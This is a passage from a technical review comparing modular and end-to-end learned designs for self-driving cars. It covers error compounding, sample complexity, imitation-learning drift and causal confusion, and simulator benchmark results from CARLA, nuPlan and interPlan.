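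Hawke and colleagues cite Brooks for the view that symbolic expert systems are inherently limited, but his work supports the rest of their case less well. He kept modules, though each of his connected sensing to action, and he described his work as "completely unrelated" to neural networks. He also listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem. Constant sensing would also not be enough for a car, because a left turn across traffic depends on where the oncoming cars will be in several seconds, which no sensor can measure.

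Brooks also warned against designing robots around obscure cases, because the added complexity makes them less robust overall. This is sensible advice for a robot that collects cans, but developers of self-driving cars cannot follow it as easily because obscure cases are a large part of their problem.

### Errors passing down the chain

In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) give compounding errors as one reason to train a driving system as a whole. The simplest version of this argument multiplies the reliability of the modules:

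R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

A chain of five modules that are each right 99% of the time is right 95.1% of the time, and a chain of ten is right 90.4% of the time. By this reasoning, a long chain would drive poorly even if each module were good.

The formula assumes that the modules fail independently, but fog or a badly calibrated sensor can make several fail at once. If all five modules failed only at the same moments, the chain would be 99% reliable. If their failures never coincided, it would be 95% reliable. The formula's result is close to the bottom of this range.

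A larger mistake is to count every module error as a driving failure. At ten decisions a second, 95.1% reliability would mean a failure about every two seconds, and such a car would not have finished the Urban Challenge. Modules repeat their work many times a second, so a pedestrian missed in one reading will usually appear in the next. If later readings or later modules correct nine errors out of ten, each module is in effect 99.9% reliable and the chain of five is 99.5% reliable. Repetition does not help when the same error recurs every time, as with a wrong map.

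Boss had both lasting and momentary errors. Before one qualifying test, the team drew the course's inner lanes incorrectly on its map. This did not affect Boss's own position, but the tracker used the lanes to predict other cars' paths, so it predicted that they would enter Boss's lane. The motion planner then found too little room to pass, and Boss stopped. New sensor readings could not correct the mapping error, which had spread to prediction and then planning. The recovery system still moved the car down the lane, and Boss completed the test.

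In the final, an oncoming robot partly hid the vehicle behind it, and the perception software briefly misjudged which way a vehicle was pointing. Boss swerved and braked close to a concrete barrier. The organisers happened to pause the whole course just then, and when it restarted, the planner calculated that the car was too close to the barrier to move. About a minute later, the car's position estimate shifted by 2 cm, which let it drive on. A product of five percentages is a poor model of a system in which a momentary error can stop the car for a minute and a tiny change in another module's output can get it moving again.

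An end-to-end network also has early stages whose errors reach later ones, but it has the advantage that training adjusts all the stages towards the same goal. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually tune a detection module for its average detection score, while the planner is meant to produce safe and comfortable driving. Missing a car on the far side of a car park may lower the detection score as much as missing one directly ahead. Engineers can, however, weight the score towards objects that matter, and they can train a planner on the perception module's actual, imperfect output. Training the planner this way makes it depend on the perception module's faults, a kind of dependence that Wu and colleagues found between modules in classical stacks.

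### Merging as a joint decision

The argument that prediction and planning belong together is easier to judge with numbers. In the earlier example of a car merging into a slow queue, suppose the driver alongside will leave a gap 70% of the time if the car edges over, but only 10% of the time if it stays in its lane. A successful merge saves 30 seconds and a failed attempt costs 20. On average, edging over gains

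0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15 seconds

so the car should try. A separate prediction module that assumes the car will stay in its lane forecasts 10%. The planner then works out that edging over would lose 15 seconds, and the car stays where it is. In nine cases out of ten the other driver leaves no gap, exactly as forecast. Engineers who judge the module by its accuracy will find nothing wrong with it, although it has led the planner to the wrong decision.

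The opposite error is more dangerous. If the module learned from drivers who nearly always edged over, its forecast would be close to 70%. A planner that treated this as a fixed habit of other drivers might count on a gap without doing anything to create it.

Hawke and colleagues write that "an isolated prediction system will always have some representational error", but they do not measure the error. Their claim depends largely on the system being isolated. The planner could instead send each manoeuvre it is considering to the prediction module and receive a separate forecast for each, in this case 70% for edging over and 10% for staying. With 20 manoeuvres and 10 nearby vehicles, each decision would require 200 forecasts. This would take more computing, but prediction and planning would remain separate modules with a readable interface.

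Both designs still have to learn the 70% figure. Drivers often edge over because they have already noticed a gap opening, so in recordings of such drivers, gaps and edging over go together even where the edging had no effect. A system trained on these recordings will overestimate the effect of edging over, and merging the two modules into one network does not solve this.

The arguments about lost information, compounding errors and merging are good reasons to change particular interfaces, but none of them establishes a limit on every modular system. A developer can pass more information between modules, include learned features in it, or let the modules communicate in both directions.

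### How many examples a system needs

Multiplying probabilities can also favour modules. A system that needs every part to work becomes less reliable as parts are added, because their reliabilities multiply. But if an accident requires several parts to fail together, their failure rates multiply instead, and the chance of an accident can be tiny. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) of Mobileye used this reasoning in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* to argue that driving software should have meaningful parts.

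Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start their argument with testing. If a system fails in a fraction ε of cases, testers need about 1/ε cases to see one failure. With far fewer, they cannot tell an acceptable system from one that fails twice as often. If developers judge an end-to-end system only by whether it drove correctly, and want at most one failure in a billion cases, they need about a billion examples just to check it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more, but they do not prove this.

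Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its camera detector and its radar detector both miss it. Engineers test each detector on a million examples and find no misses. If the detectors fail independently, the paper's theorem gives 95% confidence that both miss in no more than about 2 cases in 10 billion. If the engineers had tested the two detectors as a single system on the same examples, again with no failures, the paper's method would only have shown a failure rate below about 12 in a million.

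The detectors do not have to be fully independent. The theorem requires

P(A fails, given that B fails) ≤ c × P(A fails)

where c is a constant not much above 1. With three parts that each fail once in a million cases and c at 1.1, the chance that all three fail together is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

This result depends heavily on c. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend a low value of c with the example of detecting vehicles. They argue that a vehicle in a dangerous position is close, so it is easier to detect than most, and that unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. This argument is reasonable for ordinary traffic, but less so for a lorry lying on its side across the lane, which is both unusual and directly ahead.

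Suppose the camera and radar detectors each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss one object in a million. But if one object in 10,000 is behind spray so thick that both detectors fail, the joint rate is at least one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. To confirm that the radar misses only one in 1,000 of the objects that the camera missed, engineers need at least 1,000 camera misses, which take about a million examples to collect. The saving therefore comes from knowing in advance that c is small, and engineers know this least in unfamiliar situations.

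For the car as a whole, the paper adds up the failure rates of the modules:

P(car fails) ≤ 2 × [sum of the modules' failure rates] + P(car fails, given that every module works)

This holds as long as all the modules work together at least half the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take the last term to be close to zero, comparing it to the risk of a tyre exploding. But the term also includes failures like Boss's, in which the tracker correctly reported a stationary object and the planner correctly applied its rule for one, yet the car still waited behind a barrel. If such failures are common, the term is large, and better modules will not reduce it. The proof depends on the interfaces being adequate, which the critics dispute.

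The result also supports using parts that engineers can inspect, more than it supports training those parts separately. According to Chen and colleagues, several leading end-to-end research systems have modules with intermediate outputs, which engineers could also test one by one.

Research on programs that reason in steps offers a more general comparison. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers a learner that must find a rule and apply it repeatedly. The number of training examples needed does not depend on the number of steps if the examples include every step, but it grows at most in proportion to the steps if they include only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) describes a case that reaches this limit, where ten times as many steps can take ten times as many examples.

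Labelling the steps does not always reduce the number of examples needed, however. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs tasks in which the final answer is the same whichever rule is correct. A learner needs no examples to give the answer, but may need arbitrarily many to learn the steps. Similarly, if a car should stop for anything solid in its lane, it does not need thousands of labelled images to teach it to tell a sofa from a fridge. The comparison is loose because perception, prediction and planning are different tasks, whereas the paper studies one rule applied repeatedly. But it suggests that whether labelling the steps helps depends on how much of the intermediate description the driving decision uses.

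### Drifting away from the expert

Many learned drivers start with imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed a weakness of this method in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Drew Bagnell had worked on Boss and later made Aurora's case for inspectable modules.

Suppose the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured in situations from the expert's own driving, and the trip has T steps. If errors had no lasting effect, it would make about Tε of them. But a wrong action can take the car somewhere the expert never went. The learner has no examples to copy there, so in the worst case it goes wrong at every remaining step. An error at the first step then costs T steps, an error at the second costs T − 1, and so on:

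ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] ≈ T²ε/2

Ross and Bagnell proved that the number of extra mistakes is at most T²ε, where T is the number of decisions and ε is the error rate per decision, and that in some tasks it does grow with the square of T. For a car that makes ten decisions a second and errs once in a million decisions, the limit rises from 0.01 extra mistakes over 10 seconds to 1 over 100 seconds.

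This assumes that nothing brings the car back on course. The altered images that Pomerleau used to train ALVINN were an early fix. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a general remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's driving and then drives by itself. The expert marks the correct action for each situation the learner got into, the developers add these examples to the training data, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single error can ruin the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the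 cost can again grow with T².

The team tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a floating track that the kart could fall off. With plain imitation, extra laps by the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. However, this was a simple controller on a single track, and a fall only put the kart back in the middle. A car cannot practise its mistakes as safely on a public road. Hawke and colleagues call collecting data by letting the learner drive "extremely slow and costly", and they wanted methods that learn from existing recordings.

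In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed that even without such practice, a learner trained with a standard measure of error, the logarithmic loss, can keep the growth proportional to T rather than to its square. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the learner applies one rule throughout the trip, and that the learner could represent the expert's behaviour. Human drivers are not that consistent, and for experts who vary, growth with the square of T can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

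Steering is also hard to imitate because its angles vary continuously, so a learner can never match the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof covers learners whose actions change smoothly with the situation and involve little or no randomness. It uses specially built examples in which the learner does not know how its actions affect the system. In the paper's simulations, errors grew much less when the learner committed to several actions at a time or used a diffusion model, which generates varied actions by gradually removing noise. According to the paper, plain imitation also works if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations, which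 gives developers a reason to record many different drivers.

These results are evidence against training on recordings alone, whether or not the system is divided into modules. A learned planner inside a classical stack can drift just as badly if it learns by copying, and an end-to-end system can learn from its own mistakes in simulation.

### When more information makes driving worse

The information argument holds for the best possible planner, which can only do better with more input, but training may not find that planner. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give an example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes,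 so the car does not brake for a pedestrian. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered would have to use the pedestrian to predict braking.

The same thing can happen with a car's record of its own recent movement. De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared two otherwise identical learned drivers:

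| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Average distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The driver with more information was better at predicting what the expert would do and much worse at driving. Collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the difference in collisions is less certain than the difference in distance. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern under more controlled conditions. They displayed the player's previous move as a small number on the screen of the game Pong, and the learner's predictions improved while its play got worse.

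Their remedy is to train one network with different inputs hidden at random, so that it learns to act on any combination of them. To find the best combination, they either ask an expert about situations where different combinations lead to different actions, or run the network with different combinations and compare the scores. This required far fewer expert queries than DAgger. The method also requires inputs that divide into meaningful factors, such as one object's speed or another's position, which a hand-defined interface provides but a camera image does not.

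Other researchers have worked on particular forms of causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses learners that repeat their previous action, with a method that needs only recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to focus training on the parts of an image that matter. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes causal confusion as a "standing hazard" of imitation and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. Some researchers doubt that it is a separate problem and attribute the failures to the drift that Ross and Bagnell described.

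A narrow interface protects a learned planner only from the misleading cues it leaves out. A planner that receives only boxes and speeds cannot learn from a dashboard light, for example. But almost every driving interface includes the car's own speed. In recordings of traffic, a car that is stopped at one moment is nearly always still stopped at the next, so a planner that receives this speed may learn to stay stopped.

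## Simulation experiments comparing rule-based and learned driving

In a simulator, researchers can test two driving systems on the same street in the same rain and count each one's collisions. They can also change one part of a classical stack, keep the rest, and test how the altered system handles an unfamiliar road. Few experiments have been this well controlled. Many change several of the features called "modular" at once, and some give one system much better information than the others. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, still listed a shortage of direct comparisons and standard benchmarks among the research gaps.

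### Three drivers in an unfamiliar town

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced an open-source driving simulator of the same name and reported one of the first direct comparisons. The team prepared three driving systems in a virtual town with 2.9 km of road, then tested them there and in a second town not used in preparation.

The first driver was a small classical stack. A neural network labelled each pixel of the camera image as road, pavement, lane marking, moving object or other, a planner with five hand-written states chose where to go, and a standard controller worked the steering and pedals. The second was a single network trained to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. The third was a network trained by reinforcement learning, trial and error with rewards for progress and penalties for crashes, over the equivalent of 12 days of driving. None had an HD map,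 and all three received the same instructions to turn left, turn right or go straight on at junctions.

The hardest task was crossing town among other cars and pedestrians. The table shows the share of trips each driver completed in time.

| Test conditions | Classical stack | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 77% | 83% | 7% |
| New weather | 89% | 82% | 2% |
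| New town | 24% | 38% | 2% |
| New town and new weather | 44% | 42% | 4% |

These figures measure arrival, not safety, since the test let the drivers ignore traffic lights and did not stop a trip after a collision.

The classical stack and the imitator both did much worse in the new town, but surprisingly, the classical stack did better there when the weather was also new. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed this to the perception network, which happened to work better in the test weather. The whole system drove well when that network found the road, but otherwise the planner lacked the information it needed. The learned perception module was therefore the part that failed to generalise, whereas Hawke and colleagues at Wayve later blamed prediction and planning. But the network had been trained on only 2,500 labelled images, all from the first town, so better training might have removed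 the weakness.

The classical stack also drove farther between collisions than the imitator, but only in the familiar first town. There it drove 16.4 km between collisions with cars and 18.9 km between collisions with pedestrians, compared with 3.3 km and 6.4 km for the imitator. In the new town, neither reached 2 km between collisions of either kind. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that braking for a pedestrian was rare in training, which makes it hard for an imitator to learn.

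The near tie shows that the classical design was not obviously worse at handling a new town. But the two systems differed in their division into functions, their interfaces and their planners, so the result cannot show whether one of those features helped while another hurt.

### Scene descriptions that help a learner transfer

Two later experiments tested the interfaces by keeping a learned planner and changing only what it received or produced. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (2018), Müller, Koltun and colleagues trained several networks to drive in CARLA. Some received camera images, while others received only the output of a separate perception network that marked each pixel as "road" or "not road". Some networks issued steering and throttle commands directly, while others chose two points, 5 and 20 metres ahead, and a simple controller drove the car through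 them.

Both interfaces helped. A network that mapped images directly to steering commands completed about a quarter as many trips in the second town as in the first. Having it output points instead of steering commands roughly doubled its success in the second town. The network with both interfaces did best, and it performed better in new weather than an image-based network trained in a dozen other kinds of weather.

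The team then tested the networks on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck without further training. The network with both interfaces completed nine of 11 short runs on real roads, or all 11 if it had trained on randomly altered images. The best image-based network completed three. On three longer street routes, the truck missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt and needed rescuing once, after it got stuck on a kerb.

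Part of this advantage came from data. The perception network had learned from photographs of real streets, while the image-based networks had seen only simulated ones. But the modular design allowed the team to use those photographs, which show where the road is but not how to drive on it. The task also suited the interface, an outline of the road, because the training included no traffic. Such an outline cannot show a red light or a pedestrian's intentions.

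*Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) used the game *Grand Theft Auto V* to compare a network that received only images with networks that received the same images plus explicit descriptions of the scene, such as the distance to each point and the type of object it belonged to. Each network learned from about 3.5 hours of driving by the game's autopilot. On the training streets, networks with and without descriptions completed nearly every route. In parts of the city not used in training, perfect descriptions roughly doubled the success rate compared with images alone.

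A real car does not have perfect descriptions of its surroundings, so the researchers also trained a network to produce its own descriptions from the camera image. This network drove much better in new areas than one with the same structure that had learned only to steer. The steering-only network needed about ten times as much data to catch up. The depth and object-type descriptions helped most.

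These results count against any general claim that explicit descriptions make a system worse at handling new places, since with little data they made it better. The planner in the second experiment received the original image as well as the descriptions, so it avoided losing information through a narrow interface. Neither experiment shows what happens with thousands of times more driving data, when a network may learn to describe the scene unaided. Vladlen Koltun of Intel Labs took part in both experiments and in the CARLA comparison, so the evidence is not fully independent.

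### Good predictions and bad driving

UniAD, a research system from 2023, has separate modules for detecting and tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movement and planning. Its developers trained the modules jointly and replaced the hand-defined interfaces between them, such as lists of object boxes, with learned numerical representations. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes UniAD as a turning point because it organised perception and prediction around the final plan. UniAD also used a learned planner and built its own map while driving, so the division into functions was the only one of the classical design's four features that it kept.

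UniAD's paper won the best-paper award at a leading computer vision conference, but *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that its developers had tested the system only in open loop. In an open-loop test, the software receives a recording of a human driver and plans a path for the next few seconds. It scores well if its path is close to the human's, but the recording continues unchanged whatever path it plans. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the software's steering, so an early mistake can affect the situations it faces later. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that UniAD succeeded on only 16.4% of routes in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator.

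Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) showed in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the two kinds of test can give sharply different results. They ran planners through 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. One planner, PDM-Open, was a small network that received only the centreline of its route and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users.

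| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned, blind to traffic | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | – | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open, the network that could not detect traffic, was the best at predicting what the human would do. Drivers stay in their lane at a similar speed most of the time, so a planner can predict them well without detecting the car in front. When PDM-Open was steering, its small errors built up until it left the road, which is the drift that Ross and Bagnell had analysed. IDM predicted the human poorly but drove well. In one scenario, it took a different lane from the human and drove safely along it, so it got a low open-loop score and a high closed-loop score.

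The 2023 nuPlan competition averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, but the winning approach showed that the open-loop score had little to do with driving. Dauner's team added a learned network to PDM-Closed that adjusted only the part of the path more than 2 seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller did not use. The car therefore drove exactly as before, while its open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. An early version of this combination came first among 25 teams.

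### The rules that won nuPlan

The closed-loop scores were a surprise because the rules behind them are so simple. IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is more than twenty years old. It follows the middle of the lane and sets the car's acceleration by

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, s* the gap the engineers want to keep, and a the maximum acceleration. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration fades as the car nears its target speed. With a at 1 m/s², δ at 4, a target speed of 14 m/s and a desired gap of 10 m, a car travelling at 7 m/s accelerates at 0.69 m/s² when the gap is 20 m, slows very slightly when it is 10 m, and brakes at about 3 m/s² when it is 5 m.

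PDM-Closed runs this rule in 15 versions, with five target speeds and three sideways positions in the lane. It assumes everything else will keep its current speed and direction, simulates each version for 4 seconds and picks the one with the best score. If even that version leads to a crash within 2 seconds, the planner brakes hard. Without this crude forecast of other traffic, its score fell from 92 to 86.

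All the planners in this comparison received an HD map and the exact position and speed of everything nearby, and only the planning method varied. The result is therefore strong evidence that rules handle ordinary traffic at least as well as learned planners of that time did. The comparison did not test the effects of the interfaces, the HD map or the division into functions.

Dauner and colleagues ran the closed-loop test with two kinds of traffic, and the scores hardly differed. In the tests behind the table's figures, IDM controlled the other cars, which reacted to the planner. This could favour rule-based planners, because the traffic obeys the same rules as they do. In the second set of tests, the other cars repeated their recorded human movements, and PDM-Closed scored 93, IDM 76 and PlanCNN 73. Replayed cars cannot brake for the planner's car, but this flaw does not obviously favour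 rule-based planners.

A better objection is that PDM-Closed chooses among its 15 options with a formula that closely resembles the one nuPlan uses for scoring, while the learned planners were trained to imitate people. The human's recorded path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, partly because the simulator's controller did not always follow it accurately. A planner that scores 12 points higher does not necessarily drive better than the human did.

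Training by imitation also limited the learned planners. PlanCNN, the best of them in closed loop, was the one that received no information about the car's own motion. Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be why it did well, which would fit de Haan and colleagues' finding that a model trained by imitation can learn the wrong thing from a record of recent movement.

### Construction sites, crashes and jaywalkers

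PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its score of 92 implies that nuPlan seldom requires lane changes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) introduces interPlan, a harder test made by editing nuPlan recordings. Its 80 scenarios include construction zones, crashed cars, jaywalkers, parked vehicles in the way, and routes that require lane changes in light or heavy traffic. None of the learned planners had trained on these scenarios.

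The last column below leaves out the lane-change scenarios and averages the scores for the other five types.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary nuPlan | interPlan | interPlan without lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 | 30 |
| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 | 13 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 | 18 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, blind to traffic | 54 | 25 | 23 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 | 10 |
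| Language model directing PDM-Closed | Both | – | 53 | 43 |

Rule-based and learned planners both did far worse than on ordinary roads, and PDM-Closed stayed ahead of the learned ones. But much of its lead came from the lane-change scenarios, in which PDM-Closed and IDM never reached the lane they needed. They still scored about 60 in those scenarios because they drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. Without those scenarios, IDM falls behind two of the learned planners, and PDM-Closed leads by only seven points. The second-place planner, a learned one, cannot detect other vehicles, and it passed a parked car only because it failed to follow a bend.

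Some of the failures are what critics of hand-written rules would predict. PDM-Closed did worse with jaywalkers than the simpler IDM, scoring 48 against 66, because its engineers had set it to check only 2 seconds ahead. That was enough for ordinary traffic, but in two scenarios a crash was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that range. Another rule-based planner, which added lane changes to IDM, reached the correct lane 52% of the time. Some of its crashes happened because it expected cars coming up behind to brake. This assumption worked well only among considerate drivers, and Hallgarten and colleagues had made some of the simulated drivers more assertive than nuPlan's usual ones.

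The learned planners, however, did not generalise any better. Those that drew a path directly did worst. Among those that took account of traffic, the best was DTPP, which used a learned score to choose among paths that a separate program had generated. In this test at least, some hand-built structure around the learned part seems to have helped.

The best result came from combining a language model with PDM-Closed. Once a second, the language model chose one of five manoeuvres, such as "merge left" or "overtake obstacle", from a written description of the scene. PDM-Closed then carried out the choice, updating its path ten times a second. This raised the score from 42 to 53 with one small language model, but lowered it to 40 with GPT-3.5. When the language models had to draw the path themselves, they scored between 16 and 22. These models date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's, so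 the scores are a poor guide to what language models can now do. The experiment does show that developers can replace the behavioural planner, which critics consider the most brittle part of the stack, and keep the other modules and interfaces.

### Rule-based planners with perfect perception

Rule-based driving still outperformed learned driving in a 2025 comparison, but not on equal terms. In *Self-driving cars*, Atasever, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected highly ranked systems from several competitions and ran five of them on version 2.0 of CARLA's public test. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other offences.

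| System | How it plans | What it receives | 17 difficult scenarios | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Rules | Exact positions from the simulator, and a map | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| InterFuser | Learned, with a rule-based safety stage | Cameras and lidar | 23.8 | 60.1 |
| TCP | Learned | One camera | 12.6 | 70.0 |
| MTR+MPC | Optimisation based on learned predictions | A map and past movements | 11.9 | 12.7 |
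| TF++ | Learned | Cameras and lidar | 7.1 | 63.0 |

PDM-Lite, a relative of PDM-Closed, won the scenarios easily. It scored 99.9 at pulling out of a parking space into traffic, where no other system scored more than 2. But PDM-Lite got perfect information about its surroundings from the simulator, while InterFuser, TCP and TF++ had to find other cars in camera images. The study therefore cannot separate the benefit of good rules from the benefit of perfect perception. Atasever and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Lite's access to this information makes the result unsurprising. On the longer routes, a learned system with a single camera scored practically the same as PDM-Lite.

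The study also shows that the label "modular" predicts little about how well a system drives. The two systems it classes as modular, PDM-Lite and MTR+MPC, came first and last on the longer routes. The study attributes MTR+MPC's poor results to overcautious settings and to a prediction network trained on real Waymo recordings rather than on data from CARLA. It classes InterFuser as end-to-end, although InterFuser passes its predictions to a stage that calculates a safe speed by fixed rules.

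PDM-Lite also had the advantage of rules for detouring around the four kinds of obstacle in this test, so the scenarios were not new to the person who wrote the rules. It did less well outside those cases, scoring 22.5 at accident scenes compared with InterFuser's 53.3, even though InterFuser had to rely on its own sensors.

The rule-based planners that won in nuPlan in 2023 and in CARLA in 2025 both had perfect perception. The learned planners in nuPlan had it too, so that comparison of planners was fair. The CARLA win is much weaker evidence, because a real classical stack has to plan from its perception module's output, and perception was the classical stack's weak point in the 2017 comparison.

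### Newer learned drivers

Planners can also learn without imitating human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), trained one this way in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, where copies of the same network drive among one another and improve by trial and error. After 1.6 billion km of practice, the network outperformed earlier planners on benchmarks based on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymo's recordings.

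The learned planners that lost to PDM-Closed in 2023 had mostly learned to imitate, so imitation, rather than learning in general, may have caused their failure. Practice on this scale also gave a very different result from the 12 days of trial and error in the 2017 CARLA study, which produced a driver that completed 7% of its trips on familiar streets. Wayve's comparison with game-playing programs gains some support too, because a driving program learned by playing against itself. But the program learned only to plan. Like the rule-based planners, it received the positions of other road users directly, so it could replace the planner in a classical stack.

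Systems that start from sensor data have also improved. *UniTeD* describes a network that handles perception and planning together and reports a score of 87.3 on Bench2Drive, where UniAD scored 45.8. Each system was trained jointly and still produces separate descriptions of the scene, so the gain is evidence of progress in learned driving but does not test whether the task should be divided.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of improving TransFuser++, an older learned driver: adding a rule-based layer to it or replacing it with a newer network. In 160 CARLA scenarios, another vehicle ran a red light and crossed the car's path. The rule-based layer checked the path TransFuser++ proposed and took over when the risk was too high.

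| System | Collisions with the other vehicle | Collisions with trees or fences |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 48 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ with the rule-based layer | 5 | 7 |
| TransFuser v6, a newer learned driver | 8 | 0 |

The rules prevented nine in ten of the collisions with the other vehicle but caused seven new ones, all at one junction where the rule-based layer commanded a sharper turn than the car could make. Counting both kinds, the older network with rules had 12 collisions and the newer network had 8. The rule-based layer also ran slower than real time and relied on exact speeds and lane positions from the simulator, which the newer network did not need. The rules made the older network much safer, but in this test better training improved safety at least as much.

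### How new the situations are

Critics of the classical stack worry about situations that its engineers did not foresee, and benchmarks contain few of those. The 1,118 nuPlan scenarios that Dauner and colleagues used add up to less than five hours of driving. Even the 1,300 hours of recordings behind the simulator would cover only about 26,000 miles at an average of 20 miles an hour. A car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, as in Koopman's example, would probably not meet one in that distance. Dauner and colleagues say they did not test driving in unseen towns or new types of scenario.

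Hallgarten and colleagues checked whether nuPlan contained hard cases that the averages did not show. They examined the 51 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20, the simulation was at fault, for instance because it started the car off the road. In eight, other cars behaved unrealistically, and in 13 the planner made a basic mistake, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were collisions with pedestrians or merging cars that could not react properly to the planner. They found no lane change that required negotiating with other traffic.

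Designing rare scenarios by hand, as the interPlan team did, is an improvement, but it only covers situations the designers think of. Once the scenarios are public, engineers can write rules for them, as PDM-Lite's author did for CARLA's obstacles, and developers of learned systems can add similar scenes to their training data.

The assumptions built into a simulator also limit the new situations it can present. In *UnsDrive*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) wanted to test driving in open-pit mines, where the roads have no lane markings and their layout changes as the digging proceeds. They built their own simulator because, they argue, existing ones rely on assumptions about roads, traffic rules and driver behaviour that do not hold in a mine. Ordinary streets can break such assumptions too, for example when a police officer waves cars through a red light.

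The objection to hand-defined interfaces is particularly hard to test in nuPlan, because the planner receives every object as a box with a position, a speed and a label. In interPlan's accident scenes, overlapping boxes were the clue that two cars had crashed. Every planner in the original comparison scored zero on these scenes except DTPP, which scored 18. A person would notice the bent metal and the drivers standing in the road. A planner with camera images might learn to notice them too, but researchers cannot test this in a simulator that supplies only boxes.

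## How learned driving improves with data and carries over to new places

To make their case, critics of the classical stack must show not only that it has faults, but also that learned drivers keep improving as developers add data and that moving them to a new place takes less work than re-tuning a stack of rules. Researchers study how learned drivers improve by training the same kind of model many times, with more data or a larger network each time, and fitting a curve to the errors. They study how well a system carries over to new places by training it in one place and testing it in another.

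### A learned planner behind a hand-defined interface

The largest of these scaling studies is Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the values a network learns during training. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. Each network received the last five seconds of a scene and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

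Prediction error fell steadily as the team used more computing power for training. Given ten times as much computing power, the team got the best results by making the network about 4.3 times larger and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data.

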